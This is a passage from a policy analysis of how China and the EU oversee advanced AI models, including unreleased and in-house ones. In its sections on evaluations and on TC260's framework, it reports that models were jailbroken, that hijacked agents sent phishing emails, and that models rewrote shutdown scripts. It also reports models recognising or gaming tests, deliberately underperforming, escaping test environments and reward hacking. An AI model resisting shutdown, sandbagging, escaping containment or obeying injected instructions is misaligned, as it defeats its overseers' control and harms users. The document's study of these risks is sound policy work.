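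Several organisations have run tests of this kind on Chinese models. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

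The Chinese registry lists DeepSeek's R1 family. CAISI tested R1-0528 before the present standard took effect, but the model could have passed the standard's question tests and still produced the 94 per cent result, because those tests do not include jailbreaks. The US government had an interest in the result, and its announcement celebrated American dominance, but later Chinese tests found a similar weakness.

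Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, produced the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) at DeepSeek's request. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment covers cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran black-box tests through the API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

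The evaluators found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. When the evaluators adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

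The shutdown figures call for some caution because Concordia AI saw frequent signs in its shutdown tests that models recognised they were being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models now recognise tests almost as often as American ones. The Chinese standard contains no question that would have led anyone to look for this behaviour.

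Concordia AI also tracks models over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers from several countries. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes one of the tests used, StrongReject, which has 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40 per cent of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and a fifth scored below 60. Just 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions in one set on harmful biology.

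The 2026 reports announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describe trends among leading models generally, so they don't show how Chinese models in particular performed. In May, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

American and British testers have concentrated on what the newest Chinese models can do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the US centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent overall but never managed to run code of the attacker's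 choice, the most serious result. The best models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

Kimi K3 also attacked a simulated company network in ten attempts. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average the model reached step 17, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. That success shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, which makes it easier than most real targets. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

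CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, on a par with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so other Chinese developers' models may not all be as weak as the DeepSeek models were in 2025.

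Another American evaluation shows that results can depend on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance, including some that were not public, and found the model closer to one released eight months earlier. These benchmarks measured capability, but a company that grades its own safety tests also wants a good score, so it has the same reason to choose favourable questions.

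The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank under the industry ministry, also tests models. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and CAICT issues certificates and publishes results, mostly without names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier round, in July 2025, that tested the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu when used for coding. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to induce such output.

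In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. In the first results, agents that run on users' devices rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. A service can therefore do well on the kind of test in the filing standard but poorly when it can take actions.

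### What a filing is evidence of

A completed filing is good evidence that a company has set up a system for controlling content, and that officials tried the service and were satisfied with its answers. It also gives the authorities a responsible company to contact when something goes wrong. This evidence is useful for the Chinese government's main concern, public discourse, and it doesn't rest only on the company's word because officials test the service themselves.

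A pre-launch test result is weak evidence about how the company trained the model, and almost none about whether the model could help with an attack or resist its operators. The standard was not designed to measure these things. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

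Outsiders can't fill the gap by reading the test results either, because companies publish few of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may well have tested many of the others privately, as the filing procedure expects them to.

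The evidence is even weaker for an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs elsewhere. The filing covered a service with filters, monitoring staff and an operator who could correct it, but the downloaded copy has only the model's trained refusals. AISI warns that users can remove such safeguards and run the modified model on private systems that nobody monitors.

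## Chinese rules that reach research and in-house use

A Chinese laboratory that trains a large model but never offers it to the public does not have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, but it must follow the country's research ethics rules. General rules have required ethics reviews of sensitive research since December 2023, and AI-specific rules have applied since 2 April 2026. The review must take place before the work goes ahead, whether or not it leads to a product. For most projects, though, the laboratory's own committee conducts the review, and the state does not routinely receive the review documents.

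### Which projects need a review

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued the AI measures, which took effect on the day of publication, as Han Kun notes. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full English translation. Many details come from the 2023 general rules, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

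Article 2 covers AI research, technical development and other activities in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It has no exemption for work that stays inside an organisation and no threshold for training compute. But under the 2023 rules, the people running a project first assess its risks themselves, then apply for a review if they find that it falls within the scope.

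The measures do not mention in-house use. Training a successor to an existing model is clearly development. A bank whose staff use a finished model to summarise contracts is probably not doing research or development. Engineers using an unreleased model to write code for the next one are a less clear case, but a committee could reasonably treat their work as part of the project it approved.

Under Article 9, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that carry out such activities are to set up an ethics committee. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit". AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final text dropped those words, and interprets the result as a general duty. However, Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rules, which make a committee compulsory only for organisations whose research touches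 on sensitive ethical areas. An organisation without a suitable committee must send its projects to an outside review centre.

A committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and some members from other organisations. The employer pays for it and must ensure that it can work independently.

Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory wants to train a new model. The project leader gives the committee a plan that covers funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee asks whether the criteria for choosing training data are reasonable, whether the model can withstand interference, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether logs record enough to trace responsibility. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. After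 approval, the committee checks on the project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it.

The committee therefore learns about the model much earlier than the CAC learns about a chatbot, and it asks about more than the content of answers. But it reviews a plan rather than a finished model. The measures prescribe no test questions, pass marks or dangerous capabilities to look for, so two committees could accept very different precautions for the same model.

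If a small change to an approved plan does not worsen the balance of risks and benefits, it qualifies for a simplified procedure with as few as two reviewers. A model that changes slightly every week could stay in that procedure for a long time.

### When outside experts look again

Three kinds of project need a further review by experts whom the government convenes. They are the development of:

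- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The list does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. An AI agent that controls industrial equipment might count as a highly autonomous system, but an agent that writes software might not. A general-purpose language model could fall under the item on public opinion, whose wording resembles the test for whether a public service must be filed, but the measures do not specify whether it does.

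Article 26 allows a project to skip the expert review if it already needs a filing or approval that includes ethical requirements, and it expressly mentions the rules on generative AI services. A company preparing a public chatbot may therefore be able to rely on its filing instead. The Hangzhou laboratory is exempt from the filing rules, so it would need the expert review under the ethics rules if its model can influence public opinion.

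(In its commentary, Geopolitechs describes proof of an ethics review as something companies must submit when they file an algorithm. No article of the measures contains that requirement.)

State-owned companies under the central government apply to a ministry, and most other organisations apply to their province. The panel has at least five respected specialists in the field, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that approved the project cannot sit on it. The panel receives the project papers and the committee's opinion, can question the researchers, and checks whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of all panel members, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion.

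These experts do not work for the developer, which makes their review the most independent check in the ethics rules, but they rely on evidence the developer wrote. The authority that convenes the panel can require more material, which could include test logs, but those also come from the developer. Neither set of rules provides for the panel to test the model.

Provinces and ministries may set up outside review centres at existing institutions. The centres must have full-time qualified staff and accept government supervision. A developer can commission a centre to carry out the initial review, and the authorities can entrust a centre with the expert review, but the same centre cannot do both for one project. This rule stops a centre from reviewing its own work, but the centre still has an incentive to please a developer who may bring it the next project.

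Much of this system is still being set up. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provinces with national AI pilot zones. In August, CAICT, the state-backed think tank that also tests models, was still preparing its own ethics-review centre, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

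### What the state receives

Organisations report to a national platform that the Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for. "Listed project" here means a project of any of the three kinds above.

| Submission | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the committee | 30 days after the organisation sets it up | Members, charter and working rules |
| Registration of a listed project | 30 days after its approval | Project plan and the status of the ethics and expert reviews |
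| Annual reports | 31 March | The committee's work and the progress of listed projects |

The platform's 2023 user manual describes the same two kinds of registration. An ordinary project has no entry of its own, so the authorities may learn of it only through the committee's annual report, if at all.

The register gives officials a record of listed projects while work is still in progress, which the filing system does not. They could use it to find the Hangzhou laboratory and its model without waiting for a launch or a whistleblower. This eases the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs information to establish whom it may ask for information. But the developer's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list, and if it decides that a project does not, officials have no entry to question.

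The 2023 rules prohibit starting a project without the necessary approval, obtaining approval by fraud and going beyond what the reviewers approved. They set no fines, and the AI measures refer to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data. Organisations first investigate violations themselves. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, a higher authority or the provincial science department takes over. Anyone may report a violation, but neither text expressly allows officials to enter a laboratory and inspect its systems.

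Geopolitechs compares the system to medicine regulation because approval comes early and supervision continues afterward. The timing is similar, but drug companies answer to a government agency, while most AI developers will submit their plans to their own committees.

### Binding law and guidance

The articles of the ethics measures impose duties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "trial guideline". China's other recent statements about AI development are broader and less legally binding on developers.

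In October 2025, the legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and security oversight. The article places no new duty on developers, as AI Safety in China points out. A laboratory therefore cannot violate it by failing to test a model, though a ministry could cite it as support for stricter rules.

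*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* is more detailed but not compulsory. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

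TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidance for those who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. It also covers dangers that the filing tests barely address, warning that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain computer permissions without authorisation. It cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. A break-in of that kind causes harm during testing, before any company would apply to launch a service.

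TC260 also acknowledges that outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state media outlet CNR that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks of training records would amount to verification if officials chose what to inspect, but a voluntary framework cannot compel a developer to open those records.

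TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies have a similar limit. They set out four levels of severity and ask companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines focus on service providers, so an accident in a laboratory with no public service may never be reported through them.

The government may fill some of these gaps. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Standards for training and in-house testing could give ethics committees specific criteria to check against. Developers have no new duty until the government issues the standards and makes them mandatory.

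### Publishing a model's weights

The laboratory might publish its model's weights instead of running a chatbot. The filing rules cover services that generate content for the public, and a laboratory that uploads weights distributes the technology without generating anything for the people who download it. On that reading, publication alone does not require a filing, although the Interim Measures do not mention publishing weights.

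Leading Chinese specialists share this interpretation. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarises, they describe Chinese regulation as exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. The authors include Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two proposed AI laws, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish model weights. But they recommend "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models because misuse of open models could create extreme risks.

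A company that builds a public chatbot on published weights still has to file, and a developer that supplies technology to such a service may have to file too. Han Kun explains that the rules on deep synthesis require both service providers and technical supporters to file their algorithms if these can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Publishing weights also does not remove the duty to review the research that produced them.

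Outsiders can run white-box tests that no Chinese filing requires, but only after the developer publishes the model's weights. If those tests reveal a danger, the developer can't recall the copies.

Beijing has reasons to tolerate that risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve large numbers of users while training new models, so they benefit when others run their models. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may respond with "tiered governance" rather than a single rule for all models. Such a system could require more testing before companies publish their most capable models.

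### Export control asks a different question

In June 2026, Chinese officials led by the Ministry of Commerce also began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Proposed rules followed in October, and AI Safety in China described their likely effect as "not the end of open weight".

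Export controls protect technology that a government considers valuable or sensitive. A licensing official asks what the technology is, who will receive it and whether the transfer harms the national interest, while a safety regulator asks what the model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards work. They can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An efficient model for designing chips might be safe to use but too valuable to export, and a model that helps with cyberattacks might need no export review if its developer uses it only in Hangzhou.

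Export applications could still help a safety regulator. A developer that must apply for permission before publishing weights worldwide has to identify the model to the authorities, who could ask for test results at the same time. Unless they require those results, an export permit is no evidence that anyone has tested the model.

### What companies volunteer

By late 2026, several Chinese companies were taking their own precautions. DeepSeek had a policy on systemic risk and had commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI. The assessment gives the public independent results for one version of one model, but little information about its training. AI Safety in China also covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score a task instead of doing the task properly. Other developers can learn from these methods, but outsiders cannot confirm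 that DeepSeek used them on a particular model.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat a hacking test and check the result that matters most to potential victims. The test cannot show exactly what Moonshot removed, and someone else could train the model on the missing material.

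Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and MiniMax restricted the release of its M4 model. Limiting access gives a developer time to correct faults before many people can exploit them, especially if the developer withholds the weights. However, a company can take this precaution without publishing any test results.

All of these companies adopted their safety policies voluntarily and can change them. The filing rules do not make such policies a condition of launch.

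### Drafts of a general AI law

A general law could make some of these practices mandatory, and three groups of Chinese legal scholars have each proposed one. The drafts from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law are comprehensive statutes of around 30 pages. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations.

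The Nanjing draft gives developers, providers, deployers and users separate obligations, so it would apply to developers even if they were not providers. Its high-risk category includes systems used in critical infrastructure, justice, employment and health care, as well as systems whose capacity for large-scale dissemination, automated decisions or social mobilisation could create systemic risk. AI Safety in China describes the text as relatively abstract, and the draft's lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for a separate statute on risk regulation. Much would therefore depend on what that statute required developers to test and report.

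A *Science* article by the lead drafters of the two longer proposals takes a position closer to the current rules. It presents the focus on service providers as friendly to innovation, and favours simpler, consolidated rules with extra caution for the most advanced models. It also urges developers to give more evidence that their safety measures work. Consolidation alone would not give regulators access to unreleased models.

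In April 2026, opponents of a general law argued in one state media article that conditions were "not ripe" for unified national legislation, and in another that a systematic law was "not advisable". They feared a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The speed of revision supports them, since TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years, and the latest concentrates on agents, which the first hardly had to cover.

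A short basic law could largely avoid this problem by leaving technical thresholds to regulations. Some provisions, such as a duty to preserve training records or a power to inspect unreleased models, would not need frequent revision in any case, because they would remain useful as the tests changed. In November the planning agency also promised faster AI legislation, which could mean a general law or more rules for particular uses.

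### The five questions

1. Who is covered? The ethics measures cover organisations and researchers in China whose AI work may pose ethical risks, whether or not they have customers. A small university project may need a review, while a company that sees no ethical risk in its large model may not apply for one.

2. When does the duty start? It starts before the project does. Follow-up reviews continue at intervals of no more than about a year, or six months for listed projects.

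3. What reaches the regulator? It receives information about the committee and, for listed projects, the plan, the status of the reviews and an annual progress report. Test results, training logs and the model itself are not among the required submissions.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? Outside experts can challenge the reasoning behind a listed project, but they work mainly from the developer's documents. For an open-weight model, anyone can test the published version, though not the versions that came before it.

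5. What happens if the model is never launched? The duty to obtain an ethics review still applies to its development. If the developer's committee decides that the project is not on the list, the authorities may never receive a separate record of the model.

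## The European Union: when in-house use falls under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also starts from the market. Lawmakers based it on European product safety law, and its rules for large AI models centre on "placing on the market". Unlike China's filing rules, the Act has no general exemption for in-house use. Several provisions might cover a model that the developer never sells or publishes, but their reach is unsettled.

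The rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance. The Act requires providers to assess risks, keep documents and report to the AI Office. Providers do not need the office's approval before a launch, so the Act is not a licensing law for these models.

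### How the Act may reach a model that nobody sells

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A coding assistant that can read a company's files and run programs is a system, and the language model inside it is a model.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, goes through the provisions one by one. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to:

- providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service in the Union, or that place general-purpose models on the Union market;
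- deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) located in the Union;
- providers and deployers outside the Union, if someone in the Union uses their system's output.

Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that builds a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers in Paris seems to be putting it into service for its own use. The company is probably also a deployer, since the definition of a deployer does not depend on who built the system.

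This covers the system, but the duties to test for dangerous capabilities and report on them apply to the model. Article 2(1) mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, may close this gap. Under it, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

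A model needs tools, files and permissions to do much useful work, so a company will nearly always build it into a system before relying on it in-house. Pistillo's main argument then runs as follows:

1. The company builds its model into a coding assistant.
2. Its engineers in the Union begin to use the assistant, so the company has put a system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the assistant counts as placed on the market.
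4. The company therefore owes the duties for general-purpose models.

Pistillo also argues, more directly, that supplying a model to one's own staff could count as "making available on the market". The Act defines that term as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

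Another argument for reading the Act as covering general-purpose models used in-house is that it would otherwise apply to a company's weaker, specialised systems but not to its most capable ones. That would be odd, although lawmakers did give general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems in other respects.

### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". General-purpose models rarely qualify because their developers train them for many uses. Under Recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research. The recital treats product-oriented research as a separate category.

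The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, whereas product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would serve scientific research. A model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently or improve its training methods would serve product development, so the exclusion would not apply.

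The analogy is useful but loose. As Pistillo notes, the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific instrument, so size alone cannot determine whether something counts as scientific. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in EU data protection law, which covers applied and privately funded work. If a court followed that example, a company could describe much of its AI research as scientific, but it would still have to show that the model had no other purpose.

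Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. If own use counts as putting into service, the exclusion ends when the engineers start using the assistant, which may be months before any customer does. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, places all planning and training before that date outside the Act. The memorandum itself leaves open the possibility that the exclusion covers only some of these activities.

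The date itself may be hard to identify. Engineers who try an unfinished assistant on real work are both testing it and using it.

Article 2(8) is also hard to reconcile with the duties for the most capable models, which apply throughout a model's life. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission's guidelines define that life as starting with the first large training run. Pistillo separates the question of when duties begin from the question of whether the Act covers a model, so a provider may have duties during training for a model that the Act covers anyway. A company that intends to launch a model must therefore consider risk while training it, but one that never intends to launch can argue that it has no duties at that stage.

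### Where the argument is weak

The argument that the Act covers in-house use depends mainly on Recital 97, and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override the articles. Pistillo uses this principle to dismiss a phrase in Recital 109 that would widen the research exclusion. A company could use it against Recital 97 as well, since Article 2(1) mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. It could add that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

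Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, and people's rights are not affected. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even when the company has built the model into a system. Anyone who relies on the recital to bring in-house models under the Act also has to accept this exception.

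The European Commission's *General FAQ* also interprets in-house use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation, but its guidelines are not binding either. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

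Pistillo's case is therefore strong for systems but weaker for the models inside them. It is strongest against a company whose commercial products depend on its in-house model. A laboratory with no products or customers has the best argument that the AI Act does not apply to it, however capable its model is.

### What reaches the Commission, and when

The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so a notification may arrive before training ends. The provider estimates the compute itself and may get it wrong. It can also argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from its training compute, and if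 the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may need to do so for small "student" models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that such a model can acquire many of a larger model's abilities by learning from its outputs, but the guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute.

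*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission, gives the details of reporting. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The law requires every provider of such a model to make the notification in the first row below. The deadlines in the other rows come from the Code.

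| What the company sends | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will | Estimated training compute and any argument that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Safety and Security Framework | Within five business days of confirming it, which the company must do within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before market placement | Levels of risk, criteria for accepting them, planned safeguards and who is responsible |
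| Model Report | By market placement, with up to 15 business days' grace if the company sends an interim report | Training method, uses, test results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risks |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming an update; normally at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market | What has changed and why |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | The harm, the chain of events and the company's response |

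The Model Report is far more detailed than anything in a Chinese filing. It must include every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also attach any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not using one. These evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Their reports give the AI Office some evidence written by someone other than the company, though the company chose the evaluators and decided what access they got.

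A company must report incidents to the AI Office throughout a model's life, whether or not it has launched the model. It has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

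### A policy document but no detailed report

The AI Office may receive much less information if the model stays in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that it would mainly see the Framework, because the Code ties the Model Report to market placement. The Framework describes the company's procedures at a high level. It may set out what the company would do if a model became capable of helping with a cyberattack, but it need not contain test scores for the model its engineers are using today.

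The company should have those scores, because signatories commit to running lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life. They also commit to continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Without a Model Report, though, the AI Office has to ask for the results.

Kwon and Casper also accept the argument from Recital 97, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. If building a model into an in-house system places it on the market, the Model Report should be due then. The Code gives "placing on the market" no special meaning, and Samwald and colleagues want the term interpreted in accordance with the Act. So the AI Office should get the full report if the model is covered, and may get nothing about it otherwise.

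In practice, the company is the first to decide whether its in-house use falls under the exception. If it decides that it does, it will send the AI Office the Framework it already needs for its public models and not mention the new model. The AI Office would then have a genuine policy document and no sign that anything was missing.

A company with a public model reveals a little more. Its Model Report must describe how it has used that model to develop others, the techniques it plans to use over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ. Officials could learn from this that a successor is coming and ask about it.

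### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the available measures. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documents, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. To do so, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

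An evaluation under Article 92 would be real verification and could go deeper than the test accounts Chinese officials use, but it would examine the model only as it is on the day of the evaluation. To find out what the model could do six months earlier, when engineers first used it, officials would need an old copy of the weights or the company's records.

These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. A company that uses its model only in-house can argue that it is not a provider because it has placed nothing on the market. To use the powers, the Commission would first have to know that the model existed, which is the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, and then win that argument.

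The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned in a statement that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The statement accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. In it, they recommended creating a foresight unit and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had also drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, while some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

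The rules do not yet apply equally to all companies. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance models that were on the market before August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still test models, keep documentation and report serious incidents under the Act, but they have to show compliance another way and are not committed to the Code's Framework or Model Report.

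Slaughter and May report that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, set new, fixed dates for the rules on high-risk systems, changed how the Act applies to machinery and banned apps that create fake nude images. None of the changes they describe settles when in-house use falls under the Act.

It is harder to establish whether the Commission has used its new powers. Slaughter and May's September 2026 briefing mentions no case and says it is unclear whether the Commission would act against a company that had followed the Code. But the briefing came only a month after the powers took effect, and a request for documents could stay confidential.

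### A company that uses its model only for programming

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. It builds the model into a coding agent for its own engineers and offers it to nobody else.

During training, the company knows that its model will pass the threshold. If it planned to launch the model, it would have two weeks to notify the European Commission. But the Commission says the notification concerns models "to be placed on the EU market", so the company will probably conclude that it does not have to notify it.

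The Act covers the agent once the engineers start working with it, because the company is then putting a system into service for its own use in the Union. The research exclusion does not apply, because the agent writes ordinary commercial software. Coverage alone changes little, since programming is not among the high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, that carry heavy duties for systems.

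The duties for the model depend on what the agent's code is for. If the code runs a payment service that the company sells, the agent's work is arguably essential to a service for third parties. If so, the model counts as placed on the market, and the company must submit the notification and, if it has signed the Code of Practice, a Model Report. The company might object that its engineers could write the same code by hand, so the model is convenient but not essential. The guidelines' wording does not clearly answer this objection.

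If the agent only helps to train a successor that the company also plans to keep internal, the exception in Recital 97 fits much better, and the Commission may not be told about either model. The hardest case is a successor that the company hopes to sell in two years, because the agent's programming work today may be essential to a product that does not exist yet.

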